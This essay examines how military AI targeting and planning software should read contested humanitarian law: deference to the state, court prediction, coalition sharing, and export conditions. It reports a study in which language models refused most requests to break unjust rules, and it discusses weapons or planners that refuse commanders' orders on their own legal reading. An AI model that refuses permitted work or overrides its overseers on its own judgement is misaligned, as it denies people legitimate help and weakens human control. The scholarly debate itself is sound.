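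One argument for preferring law to a company's moral principles is that elected legislatures enact laws. According to Lawfare, law also has recognised texts, is usually more precise than moral rules and comes with procedures for settling disputes. Targeting law mostly lacks the last two advantages because its terms are vague and there are few judgments. Lawfare's own case study on humanitarian law cites Germany's position that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible. Hernandez Delgado adds that laws can carry the biases of dominant groups and that legal systems may conflict.

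On disputed law, O'Keefe and colleagues set out options for further research without choosing one. An agent could rely on its own legal reasoning, but that might lead it to radically unorthodox conclusions, and acting on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. In some cases the law may have no determinate answer.

They find it more intuitive for the agent to predict how a court would rule, because this ties its decisions to a human institution with authority to interpret the law. The prediction has to leave out improper influences, so an agent must not count an attack as lawful just because someone could bribe the judge, hide the evidence or obtain a presidential pardon. American federal judges already have to predict how a state's highest court would decide some questions of state law, and they may not base the prediction on a judge's corruption.

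O'Keefe and colleagues also recognise that many rules binding the executive will probably never come before a court. This affects how designers should define the prediction a targeting system makes. Suppose there is a 1% chance that any court will hear a case about a strike, and a 90% chance that a court would condemn the strike if it did. The chance of an adverse ruling is 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.9%, and a system that used this figure would act like the henchman and allow almost any strike. The designers should instead have the system predict what a court would decide if it heard the case with all the evidence, which gives a 90% chance of condemnation.

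The designers would also have to name the court, and their choice would determine much of the reading. An American court might decline to judge a military target at all. The International Criminal Court would look for "clearly" excessive harm, while Israel's Supreme Court might ask whether soldiers could have made an arrest.

For American forces, a statute requiring agents to refuse certain orders raises a constitutional difficulty. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether it would intrude on the president's power to interpret the law for the executive branch, and leave the question open. If it would, Congress might be unable to require anything beyond full deference. They also worry that a single federal judge could change the reading in every law-following agent at once. To prevent this, they suggest that such disputes go first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country, a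 kind of review that the opinions of the Office of Legal Counsel do not receive.

An independent reading also depends on a model acting on its legal conclusions. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested 18 configurations of language models on 1,290 invented requests for help in breaking a rule. Military command was one of 19 kinds of authority in the test. In most requests, the rule was unjust, absurd, unfairly applied or imposed without authority, or the user had a good reason to break it. The models refused 75.4% of these requests. They engaged with the reasons against obeying the rule in 57.5% of cases, but generally still declined to help.

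The results show that a model can explain why an authority has overstepped and still side with it, so a good legal answer in a test is weak evidence that a system would hold to that answer against its own government. The results do not show how often a model would refuse an unlawful order, since the users in this test wanted to evade an authority, whereas a commander represents one, and newer models may behave differently.

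### A right to attack is not a duty to attack

All four positions concern unlawful attacks, but Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons never attack unlawfully. Humanitarian law permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never requires them to, so a soldier can always choose not to fire. A weapon that attacks every lawful target in its path removes that choice.

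Shany and Shereshevsky take their main illustration from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, by way of the philosopher Michael Walzer. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have shot him, but did not feel like shooting a man who looked so much like himself. For Shany and Shereshevsky, the point goes beyond compassion, since soldiers also act from anger and cruelty. They value the possibility of a different outcome, both for the person holding the weapon and for the person in its sights. They therefore want a human to be able to intervene in each targeting decision.

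A better reading of the law would not answer this objection. A weapon that interpreted the law independently and flawlessly would spare the terminal's night workers but still shoot the man with the trousers. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that their argument could be outweighed if autonomous weapons greatly reduced suffering, and that it would weaken if engineers could imitate human restraint. They also see an important difference between such weapons and software that only advises people, because with advisory software a person still decides whether to fire.

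Their observation about permission gives a system a reason to lean towards refusal when the law is in doubt, though they do not draw this conclusion. A mistaken refusal breaks no rule of targeting law, because the law did not require the attack, whereas a mistaken attack may kill people unlawfully. This reason is strongest for planning software, since an officer can still write the plan without it. It is weaker for a weapon defending troops under fire, who may die if it refuses by mistake.

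In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, Holland Michel doubts that refusal amounts to compliance. If a weapon stops a commander from attacking a crowd, civilians survive, but the commander has not chosen to obey the law. In Holland Michel's view, the commander has neither followed the law nor broken it, and the more a machine's refusals aim at legal rules, the less able commanders are to comply for themselves. This matters for training, because officers who expect the software to catch every crime may stop looking for them. A planning system that explains its refusal and leaves the officer to decide what to do next avoids most of this problem.

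### When it helps to defer

The philosopher Joseph Raz offered a way to test whether the state deserves deference. *The Service Conception* sets out his account, in which an authority is legitimate for a person when two conditions hold. First, she must conform better to the reasons that already apply to her by following the authority than by not following it. Second, getting the right result must matter more than deciding for herself. When both hold, the authority's directive replaces her own judgement rather than adding one more consideration for her to weigh. Raz later modified parts of the account and defended it against critics in *The Problem of Authority*.

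Software may have no reasons of its own, so it makes more sense to apply Raz's test to the planner who relies on it. He has reason to avoid killing civilians unlawfully and to help his side win. The state may know from an intercepted message that the army has started drawing fuel from the terminal, and he will usually do better by accepting that than by guessing. The case for accepting the state's legal view on export revenue is weaker. Government lawyers have expertise and can see the whole campaign, but they also work for the people who want the attack. The test therefore lets the planner treat the state as an authority on the facts but not on every question of law.

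An authority can be legitimate and still make mistakes, since following it would be pointless if everyone first had to check its work. Raz distinguished clear mistakes from large ones with the example of adding up a long column of numbers. If exactly one of the numbers contains a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong, however small the error. An error of several thousand may go unnoticed until someone does the whole sum again. An order to kill prisoners is a clear mistake. To find out whether the American reading of Article 52 is wrong, a planner would have to redo the legal reasoning, which is the work an authority is meant to save him. This is a good reason to set the floor at manifest unlawfulness and no higher.

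Secrecy weakens the state's claim. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani examines a further condition in Raz's account, that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. She criticises his theory because of that condition, but it fits this problem well. If neither a planner nor his lawyer can read a legal opinion, the planner has little basis for believing that he will do better by following it.

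*Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's main test does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. If that is right, an elected government may deserve obedience even when the planner would reason better alone. This supports deferring to the government's reading when voters and legislators can see and contest it, but much less when the government hides it from them.

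### Three orders

Three orders show the differences. A commander first tells the system to plan the killing of captured soldiers. He then asks for a strike on the oil terminal, in the variant where it supplies no fuel to the army. Finally, he asks for a strike aimed at the terminal's twelve night workers. The system refused that request last week, but under a secret opinion issued since then, the workers count as taking a direct part in hostilities because oil exports sustain the war.

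| Position | Killing prisoners | Striking the variant terminal | Striking the workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full deference | Refuses as long as the state's reading forbids it | Follows the state's reading | Allows it |
| Deference above a floor | Refuses | Follows the state's reading | Depends on how the floor describes civilians |
| Court prediction | Refuses | Depends on the court | Probably refuses |
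| Independent reading | Refuses | Depends on the reading the designers chose | Refuses under the Red Cross guidance, the US manual or Schmitt's reading |

Every position leads to the right answer about the prisoners today. Under full deference, that answer would change if a government lawyer decided that the prisoners did not qualify for protection, much as President Bush decided in 2002 that Article 3 did not cover al-Qaeda prisoners.

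The floor does not protect the variant terminal, because competent lawyers disagree about whether export revenue can make it a target. If the majority of expert groups are right, a system with a floor will help its state plan an unlawful attack. An independent reading could prevent that only if the system's designers chose the majority's view, and they would need some authority for that choice. Warning the planner and recording the disagreement seems better here.

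Whether the floor protects the night workers depends on its wording. If it forbids attacks on "civilians not taking a direct part in hostilities", the secret opinion removes their protection by classifying them as direct participants. The designers should instead describe facts, and could forbid an attack aimed at anyone who is unarmed, belongs to no armed force or group and is doing a job that gives no direct help to a military operation. That wording would protect the workers however the opinion classified them. "Direct help" would still need examples, so that the rule covers a man loading an export tanker but not a lookout posing as a loader.

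A more careful opinion could still get around this floor. It might leave the workers off the target list but tell planners not to count their deaths when weighing a strike on the terminal. The floor would not block this change, because proportionality involves too much judgement to include in a list of manifestly unlawful acts. The remaining safeguard would be a lawyer's approval for every change of reading, which would offer little protection unless the lawyer could read the full opinion.

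## When allies with different readings share a system

Two allies can each have careful lawyers and still disagree about the oil terminal. If they also share the software that gathers intelligence and proposes targets, one ally's reading of the law can affect the other's attacks.

### How coalitions manage legal differences

Military lawyers use the term "legal interoperability" for the ability of allies to cooperate despite legal differences. Coalitions usually achieve it by letting each government keep control over what its own forces do, and seldom by agreeing on the law.

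A government can keep control through a national caveat, a restriction on how a coalition may use its forces. In Afghanistan, Germany kept most of its troops in the north and generally let them fight elsewhere only in emergencies. When NATO agreed in 2008 to act against drug assets linked to the insurgency, it let each government decide whether its own troops would take part, so a government that objected could stay out without having to persuade the others.

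Caveats slow a coalition down. The US ambassador to NATO, Matthew Whitaker, complained that caveats on fighter jets make it harder for the alliance's supreme commander to respond immediately (Euronews, 2025). The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, wanted "one set of rules". NATO could agree on common rules of engagement, but its members would still read Article 52 differently.

Governments can also approve targets themselves. During NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999, leaders in Washington, London and Paris reviewed sensitive targets, and President Jacques Chirac afterwards took credit for sparing bridges in Belgrade. The United States kept some of its aircraft, including stealth bombers, under separate national control, so an ally's veto did not cover the whole campaign.

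In later air campaigns, governments delegated much of this power to an officer known as a red card holder. Utrecht University describes this officer as responsible for keeping his country's forces within their national mandate, with support from legal and intelligence experts. *Optimizing Coalition Air Warfare* (Jacobsen and Andersen, 2019) explains that a central US headquarters assigns targets to jets from different countries, but each country's team must approve a target before its own jet strikes. If the team refuses, the headquarters can still offer the target to another air force.

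### The Dutch strike on Hawija

On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives inside blew up and devastated the surrounding area. PAX's *Committee Sorgdrager* puts the death toll at at least 85 civilians.

The Dutch government later appointed a commission to investigate, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija. Its 2025 report describes how the target passed through three coalition bodies and a final approval before the Dutch attacked it. According to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike*, the commission found that the Dutch had no intelligence of their own, could not check the American information, and had no Dutch military lawyer present to advise the red card holder. The United States and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada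 and New Zealand) selected and developed the targets, then passed them to other countries to attack.

Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, reports that the red card holder knew beforehand that the damage might exceed the official estimate. It also says that at least one other ally had refused the strike because of the available intelligence. If so, that ally's veto kept its own aircraft out of the attack but did not stop it.

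The Hawija strike could go wrong without the allies disagreeing about the law. A car-bomb factory is a military objective on any reading, but the Dutch could not properly assess the civilian harm because they depended on another country's information. The Netherlands is also directly responsible for the strike because its own pilots dropped the bombs. Brekelmans apologised in Iraq in January 2026 for an error "based on inaccurate intelligence", according to Shafaq News' *Netherlands admits “error” in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike* (2026).

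The Dutch improved their access to intelligence and legal advice in the months after the strike. In 2025 the defence ministry announced that it would seek letters of intent from regular partners on matters such as how they report civilian casualties. The ministry could also use these letters to ask each partner how it reads Article 52. This would take little effort and might reveal a disagreement before a war begins.

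### When help makes a state responsible

Article 16 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) makes a state responsible for helping another commit a wrongful act if the helper knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful if the helper committed it. The International Court of Justice treated this rule as customary law in 2007.

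Moynihan (2016), in *Aiding and Assisting*, divides the rule into four conditions:

- The state gives actual help, such as an air base, weapons or intelligence.
- The help contributes enough to the wrongful act.
- The state has the required knowledge, and possibly also intent.
- The act would be unlawful if the helper committed it.

Her examples show how close the connection has to be. A state that lets bombers refuel on their way to an unlawful attack probably contributes enough, but one that gives an ally's police ten jeeps for traffic work probably does not, even if this frees other jeeps for abuses elsewhere.

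Knowledge is the most disputed condition. Actual knowledge or near certainty satisfies it. The Netherlands proposed covering states that "should have known", but the drafters did not adopt this. Most commentators think the helping state must know that the act is unlawful, not just know the facts. The official commentary also refers to an intention to help, which the article does not mention.

An ally's reading of the law therefore matters to the state that helps it. Suppose two invented allies, Norland and Estmark, disagree about Article 52: Norland counts export revenue under it, while Estmark does not. In the variant where the army receives no oil from the terminal, Norland uses Estmark's intelligence to attack it. Norland believes both states acted lawfully, but on Estmark's reading, Norland has broken customary law with Estmark's help.

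Estmark's responsibility under Article 16 depends on whether Norland's attack was wrongful, so Norland's good faith would not be decisive. Moynihan says a helper must consider how its partner will interpret the law, for example by consulting the partner's military manual. If Norland's manual says that revenue is enough to make something a lawful target, Estmark can foresee the attack. Estmark could still argue that the law was too unsettled for it to know the attack was illegal, but that defence would sound weak if Estmark's own manual called such attacks unlawful.

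Article 16 applies only if the act would be wrongful for both states. If American forces lay anti-personnel mines without breaking any of their own obligations, British help does not fall under Article 16. Britain would still have to refuse, because the mine-ban treaty forbids its parties to help others lay such mines. Moynihan notes that specific rules of this kind are often stricter than Article 16.

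### Reports that Britain withheld intelligence

In November 2025 CNN reported, citing unnamed sources, that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean. The sources said Britain had long helped the US Coast Guard find and stop such boats, but feared after the American strikes began that its information might help select targets. British officials reportedly thought the strikes were illegal and did not want to be complicit.

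The suspension has been reported in the press, but neither government has confirmed it. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the report false. On 11 December a British minister, Lord Hanson, told the House of Lords that the foreign secretary and Rubio had both "dismissed" the reports. He also declined to discuss intelligence in detail and said Britain was not involved in the strikes (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Another minister, asked in writing whether sharing had stopped, referred the questioner to an earlier answer (Parallel Parliament, *Drugs*, 2025).

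Other allies made some of their positions public. Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, ordered his agencies to suspend communications with American security agencies while the strikes continued, according to a letter from the US lawmakers Himes and Castro (2025). They add that the heads of the Dutch intelligence agencies said publicly that they were sharing less, citing human rights and the politicisation of intelligence rather than the boat strikes in particular. Canada's defence ministry said its work with the Coast Guard was separate from the strikes. CNN's sources said Canada had also told Washington not to use Canadian intelligence for the strikes.

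In Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support*, Milanovic, Schmitt and Goodman (2025) argue that a state supplying information about the boats would meet even Article 16's demanding test of knowledge, because it could not claim ignorance after 20 strikes and an open promise of more. They doubt that an American assurance would reduce the legal risk enough. Schmitt and Goodman disagree about attacks on an enemy's revenue, but the argument they share here rests on human rights law and does not depend on either reading of Article 52.

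The British government has taken a different line in public. A minister quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Caribbean* (2025) said that the lawfulness of the strikes was "a matter for the United States". That works as diplomacy, but Article 16 gives an assisting state good reason to reach its own view. A claim that Britain was not involved may also need qualification. Overton (2026) reports in *UK military personnel served on US warships during Caribbean strikes* that, according to defence ministry records, British personnel were on American warships in the region during the campaign, though this does not prove that they helped with a strike.

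### What allies say about human judgement

A shared targeting system would also have to satisfy each ally's policy on AI. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares several of these policies.

| Authority | Stated standard |
|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
| United Kingdom | "Appropriate human oversight"; related guidance refers to "meaningful human control" |
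| NATO | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility |
| Australia | Lawfulness, values-based principles and proportionate controls; no operational standard yet for AI targeting |

The American standard covers weapons but generally not planning software, while NATO's wording emphasizes responsibility more. Australia's March 2026 policy requires legal reviews of new weapons but, according to The Cove, gives commanders no settled procedure for handling AI recommendations.

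The American, British and NATO standards share less legal ground than The Cove suggests. It treats them all as resting on Additional Protocol I and custom, but the United States is not a party to the Protocol and, unlike most expert groups, counts the revenue an object produces when deciding whether it is a lawful target. Two careful officers could meet the same standard in the table and still disagree about whether to attack the variant terminal, because the policies specify how much a person must judge but not which reading of the law to use.

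The article's main example is an Australian commander who receives a target from a partner's AI model with a confidence score of 0.94. He has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and his legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. He asks, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" The article suggests that the legal officer should run through a short script that includes checking the target independently of the AI and confirming that Australian rules of engagement permit the strike. These checks are useful, but 30 seconds is too short to discover that the partner's model counts tax revenue, so the allies would have to settle that before the operation.

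### Three designs for a shared system

Norland and Estmark could build a shared targeting system in at least three ways. The system could apply the strictest common rule to everyone, give each country its own profile, or follow the reading of whichever country commands.

| Design | Original terminal | Variant without army fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest common rule | Both may attack if the army's loss of fuel justifies the expected civilian harm | Refuses both |
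| National profiles | Norland may also count lost taxes; Estmark may count only the fuel | May plan for Norland; refuses Estmark |
| Commander's reading | Counts taxes only when Norland commands | May plan for both under Norland; refuses both under Estmark |

Every attack in the table would still need a definite military advantage and feasible precautions. Even in the original case, the allies may reach different results, because Norland has more advantage to weigh against the night workers' deaths.

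The strictest common rule best protects Estmark from helping with an attack it considers unlawful. But Norland has to give up targets it considers lawful, and it may respond as the United States did over Kosovo, by keeping some attacks outside the shared arrangement. The strictest rules overall are also hard to identify. One ally may reject revenue targets but require substantial doubt before it presumes that someone is a civilian, while another accepts revenue targets but presumes civilian status on any doubt. Combining the stricter rule on each question would produce a set of rules that neither government has adopted.

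A national profile works like a software version of the red card. Each government keeps its own reading and can correct it without asking the others. This suits a coalition in which each country finds, plans and carries out its own attacks, but allies usually share a system to divide that work.

Following the commander's reading gives everyone one rule at a time, which may avoid confusion in a fast operation. But the variant terminal could become a target as soon as an Estmark general hands over to a Norland general. Estmark's pilots would still be bound by Estmark's law, and their government would still be responsible for what they bombed. They would need a veto, which would bring national differences back into the system at the last moment. This design is the weakest of the three for questions on which the allies are known to disagree.

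### Where a national profile fails

Suppose Estmark's drone watches ships at the variant terminal. Its software records when tankers arrive and where the pumps are, then adds this to the allies' shared operational picture. Norland's profile permits an attack, and its planner uses the drone's data to choose the time and the aim point. Estmark's software would have refused to plan the same attack under its own profile, but it received only a request to watch ships.

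The data could contribute significantly to the attack, so Estmark may have a problem under Article 16. Before the first such strike, it might say it did not know how Norland would use the information. Milanovic (2021), in *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations*, notes that allies sometimes give each other access to whole electronic systems, which makes individual uses harder to follow. But after several attacks on export terminals, Estmark could hardly keep the feed open and still say it did not know.

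Estmark's profile should therefore control what leaves its systems as well as what its own planners may do. Estmark could attach a condition to the drone's data, such as "not for attacks based only on revenue", much as Canada reportedly limited the use of its intelligence. Blycha and colleagues propose a technical version, in which software checks legal terms attached to both data and AI systems at the time of use. Norland's system would have to apply those terms, and Estmark would need a log of each use to check that it had. A condition that only required "lawful use" would not prevent the attack, because Norland considers it lawful.

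Withholding data can also harm civilians. The Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm warns that poor information sharing between allies can increase the risk, according to Articles of War's *Challenges of Intelligence Sharing in Targeting Operations*. Suppose the drone also reveals an hour when the night workers are away from the terminal. If Estmark withholds this, Norland may attack while all twelve are there. Sharing it might save them, but would also help Norland time an attack that Estmark believes is illegal. Estmark could first urge Norland to call off the attack. If that failed, I think a minister advised by a lawyer, rather than software, should decide whether to share the information.

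Errors can also pass in the other direction. Suppose Norland's system wrongly reports that the army receives a tenth of the variant terminal's oil. Estmark's profile would then classify the terminal as a military objective because it supplies army fuel, and Estmark's planner could continue. Estmark's strict reading would still apply, but the false report would make it useless, just as unchecked American information undermined the Dutch veto at Hawija. Norland should send the evidence for its claim, such as an intercepted delivery order, and not just the label "military objective". Estmark also needs people who can check that evidence.

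Conditions on data work only while the system can track whose data it is using. If the allies train one model on both countries' records, Estmark cannot withdraw its contribution from a particular strike. Before handing over its records, it would have to decide whether it could accept every kind of attack the model might help plan. Estmark's lawyers may be able to approve a jointly trained model only if it applies the strictest common rule.

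## Conditions that supplier states attach to exported systems

A state that sells a targeting system usually knows less about how the system is used than an ally that shares one does. The seller can refuse the sale, ask the buyer for a promise about how it will use the system, or build a limit into the product. Each choice depends on a reading of humanitarian law, because the seller has to decide which attacks it does not want to help with.

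### What a seller must check before a sale

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, is the main global agreement on exports of conventional weapons. Article 6 bans transfers that would break a UN Security Council arms embargo or other binding Council measure, or violate the exporter's other treaty obligations. It also bans a transfer if the exporter has "knowledge" that the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes, including attacks on civilians.

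If Article 6 does not apply, Article 7 requires the exporter to assess whether the arms would support or undermine peace and security, and whether the buyer could use them to commit a serious violation of humanitarian law. The exporter must consider measures to reduce these risks, and must refuse the export if an "overriding" risk remains.

States disagree about the meaning of "knowledge" in Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty and "overriding" in Article 7. *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (Males and Steyn, 2025), an English High Court judgment on parts for Israeli fighter jets, records two readings of Article 6. The British government says it requires actual knowledge that the buyer would commit the crimes it lists. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, says it also applies if the exporter should have known of the risk, and cites the Red Cross in support. *Art.7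 Export and Export Assessment* (2015), a legal commentary, calls the term "overriding" contentious. Britain says it lets states weigh the risk of violations against the export's benefits for international security, while Al-Haq says it bars any export that would more likely than not lead to serious violations. In guidance for the campaign group Control Arms, Richardson (2026) advises states to take a wide view of which other treaty obligations can block a transfer.

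A supplier state also needs a reading of targeting law. If a buyer openly plans to attack export terminals because their revenue funds the enemy's war effort, a supplier that follows the view of most expert groups must treat those plans as a risk of violations, while one that follows the American reading need not.

The treaty covers tanks, aircraft, missiles and other listed weapons, along with their ammunition and parts. An autonomous weapon could fall into one of these categories, but planning software sold on its own probably does not. European Union rules cover more, because the EU's list of military equipment includes software. A 2008 common position requires member states to refuse an export licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer might use the equipment in serious violations of humanitarian law. Each government assesses that risk for itself. Britain kept much the same test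 after leaving the EU.

The United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify it, and Russia never signed. Both are bound by Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, in which states undertake "to respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions. The Red Cross takes this to mean that a state must also use its influence over other states. On that reading, a seller may have to withhold weapons from a buyer that breaks the law. Britain, the United States, Canada and Israel say the duty covers only people within a state's own jurisdiction.

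Britain accepts that this may be a minority view. It argues that the international courts whose judgments are cited against it never examined the point closely, and that a duty to control other governments would be an extraordinary burden that the drafters would have stated explicitly. That objection is weaker for arms sales than for most other kinds of influence, because a seller can refuse a sale without controlling another government.

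### What the United States asks of buyers

Under the Arms Export Control Act, buyers may use American weapons only for listed purposes, such as legitimate self-defence and internal security, and need American consent before passing them on. The listed purposes limit the reasons for using force but not the choice of targets. A state fighting a defensive war could therefore bomb an oil terminal to cut off its enemy's revenue without breaching the limit on purposes.

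Armed drones brought more specific terms. In 2015 the Obama administration published principles that required buyers to:

- use the drones in accordance with international law, including humanitarian law;
- use force only where they had a lawful basis, such as self-defence;
- refrain from unlawful surveillance or force against their own people;
- train operators, where appropriate, to reduce unintended harm.

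The first Trump administration made drone sales easier in 2018 but kept these principles, which do not specify whose reading of humanitarian law the buyer should follow.

In February 2024 President Biden issued a memorandum, NSM-20, on weapons that the United States pays for. The U.S. government's *Report to Congress under Section 2 of the National Security Memorandum* (2024) explains that certain recipients had to give "credible and reliable" written assurances that they would follow humanitarian law when using the weapons. According to Crisis Group, they also had to promise not to arbitrarily obstruct American humanitarian aid. If officials came to doubt an assurance, they had to tell the president and propose a response, ranging from seeking fresh assurances to suspending deliveries.

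*President Biden Issues Memorandum Requiring Assurances from Recipients of U.S. Military Aid* (2024) notes that the memorandum created no new obligations on how recipients could use the weapons. Recipients already had to commit to lawful use, according to The Times of Israel's *Trump rips up Biden memo aimed at Israel on rights abuses*. The memorandum newly required the administration to assess their assurances and report to Congress.

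The first report under the memorandum showed how hard such promises are to enforce. In May 2024 the Biden administration said that Israel may have breached humanitarian law, according to The Jerusalem Post. But officials said they could not verify individual cases, and they still accepted Israel's assurances as credible. Marcus reports in *Trump rescinds Biden policy meant to block U.S. arms from being used* that Michael Waltz, then President Trump's national security adviser, cancelled the memorandum on 21 February 2025.

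Two policies now supplement the statutes. The Stimson Center's *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities* says Trump reinstated his 2018 arms-transfer policy in April 2025 and added to it by executive order in February 2026. The 2018 policy forbids a transfer if the United States actually knows that the buyer will use the arms for war crimes, whereas Biden's 2023 policy forbade transfers that would more likely than not lead to serious violations. American policy has therefore moved towards Britain's reading of Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty, even though the United States is not a party to the treaty.

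The executive order *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (Federal Register, 2026) does not mention humanitarian law. It directs departments to coordinate their monitoring so that buyers meet American requirements and weapons are not diverted. The Arms Control Association's *New Trump Strategy Promotes U.S. Arms Industry* concludes that the monitoring mainly concerns diversion, not abuses committed with the weapons. The order does not change the Arms Export Control Act, according to JD Supra's *New Executive Order, ‘Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy’*.

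### Promises and built-in limits

Suppose Estmark, which rejects revenue as a ground for targeting, sells a planning system to Norland, which accepts it. Norland promises to use the system in accordance with humanitarian law, then plans a strike on the variant terminal, which supplies no oil to the army. Norland has kept its promise under its own reading of the law, but not under Estmark's. Estmark may learn of the strike only afterwards, when its main remedy is to stop further deliveries. If Estmark had loaded the system with rule set A, which ignores revenue, the system would not have planned the strike.

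The war in Ukraine offers some precedents for limits of this kind, though their purpose was not to enforce humanitarian law. In December 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that the United States had modified the HIMARS rocket launchers it gave Ukraine so that they could not fire ATACMS, a missile with a much longer range. The War Zone's *Ukrainian HIMARS Can’t Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles* adds that the Pentagon would not comment on the launchers' configuration, so the account rests on unnamed officials. Ukraine had already promised not to strike Russian territory with American weapons. The officials reportedly feared that it might break that promise, and the modification would stop the launchers from firing ATACMS even if it did.

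An analyst told DW that the United States could reverse the modification that stopped launchers from firing ATACMS. Ukraine fired its first ATACMS in October 2023, so either someone had removed the block or it did not affect every launcher.

After that, the United States controlled Ukraine's long-range strikes mainly by granting or withholding permission. In May 2024 Biden allowed Ukraine to fire some American weapons across the border near Kharkiv, and in November he extended this to ATACMS strikes inside Russia. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that a new Pentagon approval procedure had been blocking such strikes for months. A buyer that depends on permissions can therefore lose the use of a weapon it already has, even if neither the law nor the weapon has changed.

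Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, shows how a supplier can control a service while soldiers are using it. Reuters, citing three people familiar with the order, reported that Musk ordered engineers to cut coverage around Kherson in September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Deccan Herald republished the report as *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025). Musk also refused to activate the service for a Ukrainian attack in Crimea, according to DW.

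In February 2026 the same kind of control helped Ukraine. Russian forces had fitted Starlink antennas to attack drones, and Ukraine's defence minister asked SpaceX to stop them. *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (Kolomychenko, 2026) reports that the company agreed with Ukraine to curb Russia's unauthorised use. One measure was a speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour on terminals in Ukraine, according to *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (Meduza, 2026). A private company made these decisions, but a state that kept a connection to an exported system could impose similar limits.

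All these limits depend on things a machine can measure, such as the type of missile or a terminal's location and speed. No sensor can measure whether an oil terminal contributes effectively to military action, so Estmark's system would have to rely on what Norland's planner entered. A false entry about army fuel would defeat rule set A, just as a false report can defeat a national profile. A built-in reading therefore restrains an honest buyer that disagrees with the seller more reliably than it restrains a dishonest one.

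### British parts for Israeli aircraft

In September 2024 Britain suspended about 30 of its 350 arms export licences for Israel. The foreign secretary had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with humanitarian law in Gaza, and that there was a clear risk it might use British equipment in serious violations. Males and Steyn recount that officials still considered Israel committed to compliance in June but changed their minds in July, mainly because of how Israel treated detainees and how the war affected civilians, though they were also concerned about the conduct of hostilities. Contested facts and the limits on what Israel would share made the assessment harder.

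The British government exempted parts for the F-35 fighter unless it could tell they were going to Israel. Britain supplies ejection seats, tail sections and other components to assembly lines and to a global pool of spares from which Israel can draw. Ministers said leaving the programme would endanger NATO's defences. Al-Haq argued that Britain could instruct the pool's managers not to send British parts to Israel. The judges accepted evidence that Britain could not do this, because the United States owns the spares and any such change needed the agreement of all eight partner countries.

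Males and Steyn rejected Al-Haq's challenge in June 2025. They held that English courts could not decide whether the exemption complied with treaties that Parliament had not made part of domestic law, particularly on a question of defence and foreign relations. They also held that, even if a court could consider the question, it could ask only whether the government's view of international law was "tenable", and they found that it was.

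In November, the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal. Dingemans (2025), in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade*, relied mainly on the narrower reason that the government had deliberately departed from its own licensing criteria for the F-35, so a court could not use those criteria to review the government's view of the treaties. He added that weighing national security against a buyer's failure to commit to the law is a matter for the executive. GLAN, a legal group critical of the exports, says in *Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports* that the case exposes a gap in accountability. GLAN is right that neither court independently decided whether the exports were lawful under international law.

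A British court applying a tenability test could uphold two incompatible readings of humanitarian law. If Britain exported a targeting system with rules based on one reading, the court would probably accept that choice, and it might also accept rules based on the other.

In February 2024 an appeals court in The Hague applied the European "clear risk" test itself and ordered the Dutch government to stop exporting F-35 parts to Israel. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court held that the minister, not the courts, should assess the buyer's conduct under that test, but it told the government to reconsider the licence and kept the export ban in place in the meantime.

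British restrictions have since grown. Prinsley (2026), in *UK almost triples its block on arms export licences to Israel*, reports that the government has suspended or refused more than 80 licences, and that since 8 September 2026 it must also consider the unlawfulness of Israel's occupation. The F-35 pool remains exempt. Emily Thornberry, who chairs the House of Commons foreign affairs committee, wants Britain to mark its parts as not for use in Israel, as she says the Dutch do. However, Males and Steyn found no sign that the Netherlands had managed to stop parts from reaching Israel through the United States. The same problem could arise with a jointly built AI system if one country supplied the model and another assembled and sold the system. The first country's conditions would reach the buyer only if the second agreed to pass them on.

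### Whether the buyer should get the seller's reading

The main reason to build in a limit is to avoid complicity. A limit can stop the seller's product from helping to kill people, while a promise from the buyer gives the seller grounds to complain only after they have died. The seller could also argue under Article 7 that the limit reduces the risk of a violation. Rule set A might therefore allow Estmark to lawfully make a sale it would otherwise have to refuse.

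Sellers also have leverage at the time of sale that they may never have again. Once the F-35 partners had agreed common rules, Britain could no longer set its own condition without leaving the programme. A government that wants an exported system to apply its reading of Article 52 should therefore negotiate that condition before it signs.

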